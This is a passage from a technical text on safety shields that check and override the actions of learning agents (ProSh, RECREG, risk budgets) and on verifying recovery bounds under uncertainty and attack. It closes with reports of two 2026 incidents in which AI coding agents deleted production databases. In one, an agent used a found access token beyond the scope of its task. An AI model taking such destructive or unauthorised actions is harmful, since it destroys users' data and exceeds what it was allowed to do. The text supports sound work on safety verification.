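*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) tracks the remaining risk budget from step to step without a model of the environment. It limits the expected cost of violations instead of their probability. A neural network, the backup critic, learns to estimate the lowest expected cost achievable after each action. If the expected cost under the agent's action probabilities would exceed the budget, the shield shifts just enough probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost. If even that action's estimated cost exceeds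 the budget, the shield uses it anyway.

The expected cost is then at most the budget plus 2Δ / (1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's largest error and γ is the discount factor, which makes later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, the extra term is 200Δ, so an error of 0.01 raises the bound by 2 and an error of 0.1 raises it by 20. Operators will rarely know Δ when the critic is a neural network. Discounting also works poorly for permanent losses, because at γ = 0.99 a loss 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of an immediate one.

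Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks, running each only three times. It stayed under its cost limit throughout two tasks and after the first few steps in two more. In the other two, its average cost was under the limit, but the spread between runs went above it.

### RECREG and its theorem

RECREG keeps a yes-or-no check and gives each step t its own limit, εₜ. For a backup policy π, the *probabilistic safe set* S(π, ε) contains every state from which π has a probability below ε of ever reaching an unsafe state. S(π, a, ε) contains every state from which that probability is below ε if the system takes action a first and then follows π. At step t, the shield allows action a if the current state is in S(π, a, εₜ).

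Whether a system is unsafe can depend on its history as well as its present state. RECREG pairs each state with a small automaton that records how close the system is to a violation, so the requirement can include a deadline. In one test, an agent that enters a marked "bomb" zone must reach a different zone within ten steps and remain there for two steps. Encoding this recovery bound, with its deadline and durability requirement, takes an automaton with 22 states.

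Goodall and Belardinelli's main theorem is that the shielded system reaches an unsafe state with probability at most ε, whatever the task policy does. The theorem assumes that the backup policy has a risk below ε from every starting state and that the limits ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, … add up to at most ε.

In the proof, t is the last step at which the shield allowed the agent's own action. The backup policy makes every decision after step t, so the remaining risk is below εₜ. The risk before step t is at most ε₀ + … + εₜ₋₁, so the total is at most ε. If the shield never allows the agent's own action, the backup policy acts alone, and its risk is below ε by assumption.

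This argument leaves out the risk from running the backup policy before the agent's first allowed action. Suppose the server starts in Degraded, the backup policy always uses Restore, and ε is 1.2%, divided equally over 100 steps. The backup policy's starting risk is 1.1%, so the conditions of the theorem hold. The shield rejects whatever the agent proposes in Degraded, and the backup policy runs Restore. Once the server is Normal, each change has a risk of 0.011%, just under the limit of 0.012%, so the agent can make about 98 changes. These add about 1.1%, for a total of about 2.2%.

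A correct bound is the backup policy's risk from the starting state plus the sum of the limits. The backup policy's risk from the current state stays the same on average while that policy acts, and an action that the shield allows raises the average by at most εₜ. Since this risk is 1 in any unsafe state, the probability of ending up in one can't exceed the starting risk plus all the increases. If the server starts in Normal, the starting risk is zero and the operator has nothing to correct. Otherwise, the operator should subtract the starting risk from ε before dividing up the rest.

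With no end date, the limits must still have a finite sum, and Goodall and Belardinelli suggest the 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²) schedule.

### Known, estimated and unmodelled dynamics

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the shield finds the risk of an action:

- In exact mode, the transition probabilities are known and a model checker computes the risk. The guarantee applies from the first step of training.
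- In model-based mode, the program estimates the probabilities by counting transitions, then computes the risk from the estimates.
- In model-free mode, the program learns the risk of each action directly from experience. The learned risks are certain to become correct only with unlimited experience.

The two learning modes look only H steps ahead, so Goodall and Belardinelli assume that if an action's risk of ever causing a violation reaches the limit, its risk of causing one within H steps does too. This holds for a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop, because it will hit the obstacle within seconds. The assumption would fail for a fault that corrupts a server's backups over several months. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest raising H until the measured safety is good enough, and they used between 2 and 20 steps in the small environments.

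Model-based mode also needs accurate estimates. If the estimated probabilities for every action in every state are within ε′/H of the truth, the estimated risk is off by at most ε′, so the shield must subtract ε′ from its limit as a safety margin. The number of trials needed for each action in each state grows with (H/ε′)² and with the number of states. For a model with three states and three actions, a ten-step lookahead and a margin of 0.1%, the formula gives about 1.7 billion trials at 99% confidence. This is the worst case, and most systems would need far fewer. But the trials include Restore, which destroys one server in a hundred, so the data would have to come from copies.

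The program can estimate the risk by simulating many futures instead of computing it. With the margin of 0.0005 and the error probability of 0.0001 used in the experiments, the proof requires about 79 million simulated futures per check, but the program ran only 8,124. The proof's formula is very conservative when violations are rare, so the true shortfall is probably much smaller, but the guarantee doesn't cover those runs. The chance of a mistaken check also grows with the number of steps, so an error probability of 0.0001 per step allows up to a 4% chance of at least one mistake in 400 steps.

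### How much of the risk to subtract

With equal limits, an agent that takes no risks early on can't save its allowance for later. Goodall and Belardinelli instead track the remaining allowance, which starts at ε. After each action, they have to decide how much to subtract.

Subtracting each action's whole future risk from the balance counts the same risk more than once. Suppose moving the server to a new machine takes ten stages, each with a 0.1% chance of destroying the data, and the backup policy would also finish the move. The first stage has a future risk of just under 1%, so a balance of 1% is enough to start. If the shield then subtracts the whole amount, almost nothing is left. The second stage has a future risk of about 0.9%, so the shield blocks it, even though the first subtraction already included that risk.

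Goodall and Belardinelli therefore subtract only the risk of a violation at the current step and adjust the balance to account for the system's survival. After the first stage, the balance is 0.9%, just enough for the other nine stages.

This rule works for the move, but it can fail badly when an action causes danger later. Suppose the server starts in Normal, the backup policy always uses Restore, and the balance is 0.012%. A change has a future risk of 0.011%, so the shield allows it. A change can degrade the server but not destroy it, so its immediate risk is zero and the balance stays the same. The shield therefore keeps allowing changes until one degrades the server. The backup policy then runs Restore, which has a 1.1% chance of ending in loss, about 90 times the original balance. The theorem doesn't cover this rule, because the limits at successive steps no longer add up to ε.

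The risk-carrying shield avoids both mistakes. Before the first change, it must reserve 1.1% for the possibility that the server will be Degraded. That leaves about 0.001% for Normal, which is too little for a second change. The extra numbers it uses prevent the error, though they also slow learning.

### The two shields compared

Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG in exact mode against the risk-carrying shield in four environments where both methods knew the transition probabilities.

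| Environment | Target probability of safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: reward | Risk-carrying: safety | Risk-carrying: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.933 |
| Colour bomb, with the ten-step deadline | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

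RECREG earned more reward in all four. Each method narrowly missed one target, RECREG in media streaming and the risk-carrying shield in colour bomb. (The appendix gives the colour-bomb target as 0.975, which the risk-carrying shield met.) Both shortfalls are about one standard error, so chance could explain them. But in media streaming the agent has to keep a data buffer from running empty, and refilling it slowly may do no harm until several steps later. Subtracting only the immediate risk is least reliable in this kind of task, so that rule may have contributed to RECREG's shortfall.

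The learning modes had more trouble with Pacman, the largest of these environments, with 8,124 states. The agent had to collect a piece of food, worth a reward of 1, and avoid a ghost. In model-free mode it earned 0.91 on average but stayed safe with a probability of only 0.894. In model-based mode it stayed safe with probability 0.984, close to the target, but earned only 0.06.

Goodall and Belardinelli also combined RECREG with a neural-network world model for the Atari game Seaquest. One requirement was that a submarine surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shield cut violations by about 86% compared with the same agent without a shield, and the average score was slightly higher. These results are evidence that the method helps, but they don't bound the total risk, because the shield's risk limit was a constant 1% per step and games lasted up to 27,000 steps.

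### How shields go wrong

Sometimes no action passes the check. For example, if the server's installer is broken, the only repair is Restore, and a limit of 0.5% rules it out. Brorholt and colleagues' shield then allows any action whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the best available. This is sensible, but the limit no longer holds. In their aircraft environment, where a plane has to avoid another that changes altitude at random, the shield relied mostly on this fallback. About 8% of episodes were unsafe at every lookahead they tried, despite the 5% limit. Because the agent's behaviour may not reveal that the limit no longer holds, an operator should log every use of the fallback.

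A poor backup policy makes the shield block reasonable actions. A yearly bound of 1% allows 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per change. At that level, a backup policy that always uses Restore would stop the agent from working at all, whereas one that uses Rebuild would let every change through. A backup policy that works in the model but not in practice, for instance because the staff no longer have the installer, is more dangerous. The shield then allows too much, and the problem stays hidden until someone runs the policy.

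The shield may also intervene all the time. The signs are a high share of replaced actions and a low reward. The limit may be too strict, or the agent may never have learned what the shield allows. In Recovery RL, the agent learns as if its proposed action had run, even when the recovery policy replaced it. Goodall and Belardinelli warn that such an agent can keep proposing unsafe actions. RECREG gives a rejected action a value of zero, so the agent learns to propose something else.

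Early in learning, risk estimates can be too high or too low. Brorholt and colleagues' shield starts with no data, so it classifies almost every action as unsafe and doesn't distinguish actions known to be dangerous from untried ones. To keep the agent learning, they let it ignore the shield on 5% of steps and choose any action at random, which would be reckless on a real server.

Pessimistic estimates didn't always make the agents safer. In the aircraft environment, the agent's first route was imperfect, but the data it collected there narrowed the ranges and made the route look safer than better ones it had hardly tried. The shield then kept it on that route. Updating the shield more often made this worse: 12.9% of episodes were unsafe when the program updated it every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0% when it did so every 2,000. An operator can detect such errors by comparing the number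 of violations the shield predicted with the number that occurred, if violations are common enough to count. Permanent losses should be too rare for this, so the comparison has to use rehearsals on copies or milder events such as missed deadlines.

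## Checking the bound when probabilities are uncertain

The 0.01 chance that Restore destroys the server is an estimate, and every figure for Restore so far depends on it. Suppose the operator knows only that an attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95 and loses the server with a probability between 0.005 and 0.03. If the operator always chooses Restore, the chance of return is success / (success + loss), which could be anywhere from 0.85 / 0.88, or 0.966, to 0.95 / 0.955, or 0.995. The single estimates gave 0.989, so a bound of 0.98 held. With these ranges, the operator can no longer be sure that it holds.

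### An opponent who picks the probabilities

An *interval MDP* gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single one. To find out what holds for every value in the ranges, researchers imagine an opponent, usually called "nature". After each action, the opponent picks outcome probabilities that lie within the ranges and add up to one. A *robust MDP* generalizes this by letting the set of allowed probabilities have any shape.

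*Robust value iteration* adds this opponent to the recursion for finding the best repair policy. Garud Iyengar published it in 2005, as did Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui independently. For every state outside the safe set,

xₙ(s) = max over actions a of [ min over allowed P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · xₙ₋₁(s′) ].

The operator picks the best action, knowing that the opponent will then pick the worst probabilities for it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey of the field, gives a short procedure for finding the opponent's choice. For example, in the second round for Restore, the values from the first round are 0 for Lost, 0.85 for Degraded and 1 for Normal. The ranges for Lost and Normal limit the probability of staying Degraded to between 0.02 and 0.145.

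1. Give every outcome its lowest probability: 0.85 for Normal, 0.02 for Degraded and 0.005 for Lost. This leaves 0.125 to hand out.
2. Raise the worst outcome, Lost, to its maximum of 0.03. This leaves 0.100.
3. Raise the next worst, Degraded, as far as the remainder allows, which is to 0.12.
4. Nothing is left for Normal, which stays at 0.85.

The value of this round is 0.85 + 0.12 × 0.85 = 0.952. The next is 0.964, and the values converge to 0.966. The 0.952 is also the worst-case probability of getting the server back within two hours using Restore, compared with 0.981 under the single estimates. A two-hour target of 0.95 is therefore still met in the worst case, but the bound of 0.98 on eventual return is not.

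Sorting the outcomes from worst to best avoids a long search. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an action with 21 possible outcomes allows the opponent nearly 3.9 million extreme choices, one of which must be the worst.

A verifier can check PCTL formulas in the same way. For P≥0.98 [F safe], it finds the lowest probability of reaching a safe state over all policies and all choices by the opponent. In 2013 Alberto Puggelli and three colleagues proved that checking PCTL on interval MDPs takes polynomial time. By the usual convention, a bound must hold for every policy, so the policy and the opponent both minimize the probability, and a linear program can find the minimum. If competent staff choose the policy, they maximize the probability while the opponent minimizes it. According to the survey,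 the natural linear program then becomes a nonconvex problem, so programs use robust value iteration instead.

Large models still take time to check. Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál (2014), in *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs*, first shrink them by merging states that behave alike. The merging takes time exponential in the number of uncertain branches, but they found that large models in practice can have few such branches. Checking takes longer for richer logics such as linear temporal logic, which describes whole infinite histories. Bahmani and colleagues prove that, for this logic, even deciding whether the best guaranteed probability is 0 or 1 can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Their programs handled models with up to 14.9 million transitions when the opponent couldn't remove a transition.

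### A range that includes zero

Suppose the operator knows only that an attempt at Rebuild succeeds with a probability between 0.1 and 0.6. The worst-case chance of eventual return is still 1, but the worst-case average time rises from 8 hours to 40. If the range starts at 0, the opponent can pick 0 at every attempt, so the worst-case chance of return is 0. Any lower limit above 0, even one in a billion, keeps that chance at 1.

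A deadline removes the jump. Six attempts fit within 24 hours, so the worst-case chance of meeting that deadline is 0.47 when the lower limit is 0.1, about 0.006 when it is 0.001, and 0 when it is 0.

Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP *stable* if every transition is either impossible or has a lower probability limit above zero. In a stable model, the deletion method for almost-sure return gives the same answer as in an ordinary MDP. In an unstable one, the opponent can remove transitions by giving them zero probability, and Bahmani and colleagues' faster methods no longer work. But a lower limit of zero on the chance of *loss* does not affect a worst-case bound on return, because an opponent who wants recovery to fail would never choose zero.

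Trials can raise the lower limit above zero. One success in ten attempts at Rebuild shows, with 95% confidence, that the probability of success is at least 0.0025. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, return is then almost sure, but it could take about 1,600 hours on average. If every attempt fails, the lower limit stays at zero, however many attempts are made. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a coin that has so far shown only tails. The chance of eventually seeing heads is 1 if heads has any positive probability and 0 if it has none, and no finite number of tails can show which is true.

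Some programs assume that every listed transition has a positive probability. In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) take the list of possible transitions as known and raise any lower limit below 0.0001 to that figure. This is reasonable for estimating costs or rewards, but for a claim of almost-sure return it assumes the conclusion, because a repair that never worked would still be assigned a positive chance of success and pass. An auditor should find out whether each positive lower limit came from data or a default setting.

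### When the opponent is too powerful

Robust value iteration lets the opponent choose probabilities separately for each action in each state. This property, called *rectangularity*, can make the result too pessimistic when the same unknown affects several steps.

Suppose a recovery has to copy data from two machines in turn. Each copy fails with a probability equal to a tenth of that machine's share of the traffic. The shares add up to one, but the operator knows only that each is between 0.3 and 0.7. The worst split is 0.3 and 0.7, where both copies succeed with probability 0.97 × 0.93 = 0.902. A check that assumes the worst share separately for each copy would give both machines 0.7, which is impossible, and compute 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.865. It would then reject the true claim that the recovery succeeds with probability at least 0.90. Choosing the shares separately can only lower the computed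 probability, so the check may reject a true bound but will not accept a false one.

For discounted rewards, the survey reports a result by Wiesemann and colleagues that finding the worst-case value of a given policy takes polynomial time when the allowed set is convex and rectangular, but is NP-hard when choices in different states depend on each other. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) addresses models whose probabilities depend on a few shared quantities, such as the traffic split. Its method samples values of these quantities, checks the model at each one, and fits an approximation that is accurate to within a margin for most values. If the checks are simulations, their error margin adds to that of the approximation. The operator can then make a claim, with a stated confidence, about most traffic splits but not about the worst one.

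The opponent may also be able to change the probabilities between attempts. A backup system with a manufacturing defect has an unknown but fixed failure rate, whereas one whose reliability depends on who is on shift has a rate that varies from one attempt to the next. Iyengar called these *static* and *dynamic* uncertainty and proved that, with rectangular sets, the worst-case reward is the same for both. Under Always Restore, for example, the opponent's best choice is a success rate of 0.85 and a loss rate of 0.03 at every attempt, so it gains nothing from being able to change them.

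The difference matters when the unknown probabilities depend on each other, because the operator can then learn about later attempts from early ones. Suppose there are two installers, and exactly one of them works on this hardware. If which one works is fixed, the operator can try both and is certain to recover. If an opponent can choose again before each attempt, it can always break the installer the operator is about to use, and the server never returns. This case should be modelled as a short list of complete alternatives, one of which is true throughout. Averaging them isn't a substitute, as Moldovan and Abbeel's example showed. But with many alternatives, deciding whether some policy makes the server return almost surely is PSPACE-complete.

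The result also depends on whether the opponent moves first. If the operator has time for only one attempt and tosses a coin to choose the installer, the chance of recovery is 0.5 when the opponent has already committed and 0 when it can see the result of the toss. In an example in the survey, this difference in order changes the reward the agent can guarantee from 75 to 55.

### Getting the ranges from trials

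Suppose the staff rehearse Restore 1,000 times on copies of the server. It succeeds 900 times, leaves the copy Degraded 90 times and destroys it 10 times. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method whose ranges contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. To have 95% confidence that the ranges for all three outcome probabilities are right at once, the analyst splits the 5% allowance for error among them.

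The most common method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 26,500 simulations to estimate a probability to within 0.01 at 99% confidence. With 1,000 trials, the range is the observed frequency plus or minus 0.049 for every outcome, however rare. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) recommends replacing it with one of two standard methods for yes-or-no trials, the Wilson score interval with a correction for small samples or the Clopper–Pearson interval. The limits of the Clopper–Pearson interval are the probabilities at which a count at least as extreme as the observed one would have a chance of half the error allowance. For rare events, this interval is narrower than the range from Hoeffding's inequality.

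They also point out that an analyst can save trials by estimating only what the bound depends on. If the staff repeat Restore until it either works or destroys the server, only the 910 conclusive attempts matter, and 10 of those destroyed the server. The analyst then needs to estimate only the probability that a conclusive attempt destroys the server, and only the upper limit of that estimate matters for checking the bound.

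| Method | Range for success | Range for loss | Worst-case chance of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.851–0.949 | 0–0.059 | 0.935 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.874–0.921 | 0.004–0.020 | 0.977 |
| Clopper–Pearson, conclusive attempts only | – | – | 0.981 |

The same 1,000 trials therefore fail a bound of 0.98 under two methods and pass it under the third. The analyst has to choose the method before seeing the results, because picking the most favourable one afterwards would lower the confidence below 95%.

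Meggendorfer and colleagues tested their improvements on nine benchmark questions. They reached the same precision with 2 to 134 times fewer samples than Hoeffding's inequality applied to every transition, and the reduction was more than tenfold in six of the nine. In the most extreme case, they needed 455 samples instead of 61,140. Most of the reduction came from skipping probabilities that don't affect the answer, such as Rebuild's exact success rate in a question about eventual return. In a separate comparison, better intervals alone reduced the number of samples by a factor of only about 1.3.

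Bounds on rare losses take the most trials to check. To rule out a loss rate above 1% at 95% confidence, the staff need 299 trials in a row without a loss, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. If one trial ends in a loss, they need 473 trials in total. A system with a true loss rate of 0.5% meets the bound but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a loss.

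For the yearly bound of 1%, the limit per change was 2.75 × 10⁻⁷. Checking that directly would take about 11 million changes without a loss. Testing the steps separately takes fewer trials. If the staff already know that one change in a hundred degrades the server, they need to show only that a repair loses it at most 2.75 × 10⁻⁵ of the time, which takes about 109,000 repairs without a loss. That is still far more than most operators could rehearse, and the reduction depends on the repair working equally well whatever caused the fault.

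The number of trials needed for each probability grows slowly with the number of probabilities in the model. If the 5% has to cover 1,000 separate probabilities, each gets an allowance of 0.005%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 986 clean trials instead of 299. RECREG needs far more, about 1.7 billion trials for a three-state model, because its formula requires the same high accuracy for every probability, however little that probability affects the result.

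### Looking at the data more than once

Operators usually run a batch of trials, say a hundred, check whether the bound passes, and run another batch if it doesn't. Each check may have only a 5% chance of error, but the chance that at least one is wrong is higher. Kueffner and colleagues prove that with the usual intervals and unlimited checks, some interval is certain to miss the true value. They found that six of the seven earlier methods of this kind that they list, including Suilen and colleagues', fail to correct for repeated checks, and conclude that this invalidates the proofs of correctness. The seventh had a sound proof, but a bug in its original program skipped the correction.

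One remedy is to give the i-th check a share 6 / (π²i²) of the 5%, the same schedule that keeps a lifetime risk finite. Shares that halve at each check can also add up to 5%, but with evenly spaced checks the ranges then never narrow to the true value.

A *confidence sequence* is more efficient. It gives a range after every trial, and with probability at least 95% all the ranges contain the true value, so the staff can check the results and stop at any time. Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on benchmark models and measured how many samples each needed relative to the best method on the same model. On average, the earlier method with the sound proof needed 50 times as many, and their best confidence sequence needed 1.3 times as many. Part of that gap comes from the older method's settings, since the same general approach with a better schedule and Clopper–Pearson intervals needed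 about 6 times as many.

All these methods assume that the probabilities stay the same while the trials go on. Suilen and colleagues offer an alternative, *linearly updating intervals*, for when they might not. The analyst starts with a range and decides how many trials it is worth. If the starting range is worth n trials and N new trials include k losses, then

new limit = (n × old limit + k) / (n + N),

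for the lower and the upper limit alike. Suppose the range of 0.005 to 0.03 for Restore's loss rate is worth 100 trials, and 100 new trials include one loss. The new range is 0.0075 to 0.02. A Clopper–Pearson interval from the 100 new trials alone would be much wider, from about 0.0003 to 0.054.

When new results fall outside the old range, the method gives the old range less weight, so the range can widen again. Suilen and colleagues also capped the weight of past data, then swapped the effects of two actions partway through a test. Of the methods they tested, only theirs found the best policy both before and after the swap. They also tried single estimates with no range, which often predicted better performance than the policy delivered. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) points out that the narrower, updated ranges are not guaranteed to contain the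 true probabilities, although they have done well in tests.

Probability ranges can also help decide when an AI agent may change its policy. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* recommends building on "safe policy improvement", which accepts a new policy only if it is at least as good as the old one under every model consistent with the data. Existing versions need a lot of data and work mainly on small models.

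### Weighing the possible models

Unlike a range, a Bayesian analysis gives each possible model a probability and updates those probabilities as results come in. Suppose the operator considers loss rates of 0.5%, 1% and 3% possible for Restore, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. After 100 attempts with one loss, the probabilities become 26%, 62% and 12%, and the weighted average loss rate is 1.1%. The operator can use that average as the chance of losing the server at the next attempt, but there is still a 12% chance that the real rate is 3%.

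Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a figure that is unlikely to understate the true risk. Their main method works as follows:

1. Rank the models from most to least probable, given the data.
2. Keep each model whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that model and all the more probable ones.
3. Take the highest risk that any of the remaining models gives to the proposed action.

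They prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true model, then with probability at least 1 − δ this figure never falls below the true risk, however long the system runs. This holds because data from the true model seldom lower that model's probability by much. The chance that it ever drops below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Many confidence sequences use the same result, which bounds the chance that a gambler in a fair game ever multiplies the original stake by 1/δ.

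With δ = 5%, the operator's α has to be just under 0.0125, because the true model could be one with a prior of 25%. After one loss in 100 attempts, all three models remain, and the bound on the loss rate is 3%. After 146 attempts without a loss, the 3% model would drop out and the bound would fall to 1%. The trial method needed 299 for the same bound. The operator needs fewer attempts only because the prior ruled out a loss rate of 2% before the first trial. If the true rate is 2%, the theorem doesn't apply, because it requires the true model to be on the list.

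A longer list makes this mistake less likely but the bound more pessimistic. With 1,000 equally probable models, α must be below 0.00005, so even very improbable models stay in the calculation. Bengio and colleagues saw the effect in a simulation where an agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and any reward above a threshold caused a fatal explosion. The safeguard rejected almost every action when α was small, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. Intermediate values did about as well as the plain weighted average, which has no such guarantee.

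They also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed process. Once there is enough data, the model with the highest product of probability and predicted risk gives an upper limit on the true risk. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so an operator can't tell when the limit starts to hold. They list other open problems, including how to compute these probabilities for realistic models and how to correct for errors if a neural network estimates them.

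| Approach | What the operator can claim | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges from trials | The method had at most a 5% chance of giving wrong ranges, and if they are right, the chance of return is at least 0.977 | Independent trials that resemble real repairs |
| Weighted average of models | Given these beliefs and results, the chance of loss at the next attempt is 1.1% | The whole prior |
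| Bengio and colleagues' cautious bound | With probability at least 95%, the risk is never above the stated figure | The true model being on the list, with at least the assumed prior probability |

For a lifetime bound of 1%, a confidence of 95% is too low, because the 5% chance that the ranges are wrong is larger than the risk the bound allows. Raising the confidence takes fairly few extra trials. Ruling out a loss rate above 1% takes 299 clean trials at 95% confidence and 688 at 99.9%, while ruling out a rate above 0.1% at 95% confidence takes about 3,000.

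## Allowing for adversaries and events missing from the model

Rehearsals narrow the ranges for the outcomes in the server's table, but an outcome that nobody listed has no range. The table has no transition from Rebuild to Lost, so the policy of always choosing Rebuild has had a probability of return of 1 in every check so far, even when its success rate could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.6. An outcome can be missing because nobody knew about it, because an opponent deliberately causes it, or because one event causes two failures that the model treats as separate.

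### A transition nobody listed

Suppose each attempt at Rebuild really has a 0.001 chance of destroying the server, perhaps because the installer occasionally formats the wrong disk. The chance of staying Degraded falls to 0.499, and the probability of return is 0.5 / 0.501, or about 0.998.

| Claim about always Rebuild | As modelled | With the unlisted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Back within 24 hours of a fault | 0.984 | 0.983 |
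| Eventual return from one fault | 1 | 0.998 |
| Never Lost during a year of 36,500 changes | 1 | 0.48 |
| Never Lost, with no end date | 1 | 0 |

Someone who cares only about the next outage can ignore the omission. Over a year, though, the omitted risk gives the server a 52% chance of ending up Lost, and over an unlimited period loss is certain, as with any constant risk. Rehearsals are unlikely to reveal the problem, since there is a 90% chance that a hundred attempts on copies would all avoid the loss.

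The table also assumes that a change by the AI agent can degrade the server but never destroy it outright. If one change in a million destroyed it, the chance of loss within a year would be 3.6%, well above the 1% bound, however good the repairs were.

### Noise without limits

A model with continuous measurements can have the same gap between the short and the long run. Suppose a cooling system returns a machine room to its target temperature every hour, with a random error that has a standard deviation of one degree, and an error of more than five degrees ruins the hardware. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of ruin is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ in any hour and 0.5% in a year, and it approaches 1 over the long run. If the modeller cuts the distribution off at five degrees, the chance is always zero. The two models differ by less than one part in a million at each step, and no realistic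 amount of data would be enough to tell which is right.

*Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) proves a general result for systems whose transition probabilities vary continuously with their state. If a region is compact (for measurements like temperature, this means bounded and including its own edge), the chance of staying in it forever is zero from every starting point, unless it contains an *absorbing* set. A set of states is absorbing if a system inside it stays inside with probability one. Under normally distributed noise, no bounded region contains an absorbing set, because a single large shock can carry the system out from anywhere.

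The proof uses the set of states from which the system is certain to stay in the region for at least n steps. This set shrinks as n grows, and its limit is the largest absorbing set. If the limit is empty, compactness implies that the set is already empty for some finite n = m. Every starting state then has at least a fixed positive chance of leaving within m steps, so the chance of staying falls to zero as the number of steps grows.

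They also show that a small change to any model can remove a guarantee of staying inside the region forever. If the system has a probability δ > 0 at each step of jumping to a random place that may lie outside the region, the probability of staying inside forever drops to zero everywhere, even where it used to be one, however small δ is. Over a fixed number of steps the effect is modest, because the error of the approximation methods they build on grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

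Unbounded noise can also make a recovery bound too optimistic. In a continuous model, a lost region is an absorbing set outside the safe set. If the modeller adds normally distributed noise to every quantity, including the share of the customers' data still intact, no such set exists, and a wiped disk in the model will eventually regain its data by chance. Anyone who finds almost-sure return in a continuous model should check that permanent damage is permanent in that model.

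### An opponent who picks the moment

Unlike a random fault, an attacker can choose the worst moment to act, based on what the staff are doing. Suppose an attacker with access to the backup storage can corrupt the backup while Restore is loading it, and that this always destroys the server. The table shows the highest probability of return the staff can achieve with no interference, with accidental corruption in a random 1% of Restore attempts, and with the attacker.

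| Deadline | No interference | Random, 1% of attempts | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.981 | 0.970 | 0 |
| 24 hours | 0.9997 | 0.9993 | 0.984 |
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a two-hour deadline the staff have to use Restore, so the attacker always wins. With 24 hours, the attacker changes the best policy as well as the probability of success. Without interference, the best policy was to try Rebuild up to five times and then switch to Restore. One recovery in 32 reaches the switch, and the attacker then destroys the server, so that policy now succeeds with probability 0.969. The best policy is now to try Rebuild up to six times, which succeeds with probability 0.984. The possibility of an attack is enough to make Restore useless, even if the attacker never strikes.

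Widening the ranges a little doesn't protect against an attacker with access to the storage. Such an attacker raises Restore's chance of loss to 1, while the worst case in an interval MDP is only the top of the range, 0.03.

The table's rate of one fault per hundred changes covers only accidents, so it no longer applies if an attacker can also cause faults. If an attacker degrades the server after every change and the staff always use Restore, the chance that the server is Lost after a day's hundred changes rises from 1.1% to 67%. A risk budget that counts repairs is safer here than one that counts changes, because the staff control how often they run Restore.

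All these figures depend on the list of actions available to the attacker. If the attacker can also replace the installer that Rebuild uses, every entry in the last column is 0. The rPATL games that separated the staff's moves from the AI agent's can include an attacker as another player, and the auditor has to check the attacker's moves in the same way.

*Probabilistic Obstruction Temporal Logic* (Leneutre, Malvone and Ortiz, 2025) defines a logic in which one player can temporarily disable transitions, each with a cost, as long as the total at each step stays within a budget. This player is meant to be a defender who reconfigures a network to block an intruder, and the costs represent disruption to normal service. For a recovery bound, the roles can be reversed so that the attacker disables transitions. The claim is then that no attacker with a budget of, say, 4 can push the probability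 of return below 0.95. If blocking a successful Rebuild has a cost of 5, the claim holds for the policy of always choosing Rebuild, with the original probabilities. With a budget of 5, the probability of return under that policy falls to 0, because the attacker can block every attempt.

Checking such a formula takes polynomial time, as it does for PCTL. But the models in Leneutre and colleagues' logic are Markov chains, so someone has to choose the staff's repair policy before checking a formula, and a policy that is best against accidents may be poor against an attacker.

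### When the fault takes the repair with it

One event can also cause both a fault and a failed repair without an attacker. Two incidents in 2026, each involving an AI coding agent, show how easily this happens with backups.

On 26 February, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website with Terraform. Terraform creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a file listing the ones it manages. Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that this file was still on an old laptop, so Terraform created duplicates of existing resources. While the agent was removing the duplicates, Grigorev gave it an archive of the old files. The agent unpacked the archive, which put the real course platform on Terraform's list, and then ran the command that deletes everything on the list.

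The database, which held two and a half years of students' work, disappeared together with its automated snapshots. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. The hosting company, Amazon Web Services, found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

The second incident hit PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates it to 24 April and describes an agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, that was working on a task in a test environment. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that happened to work for the whole account, and used it to tell the hosting company, Railway, to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that the company's founder, Jer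 Crane, said the backups were on the same volume, so a single call deleted both.

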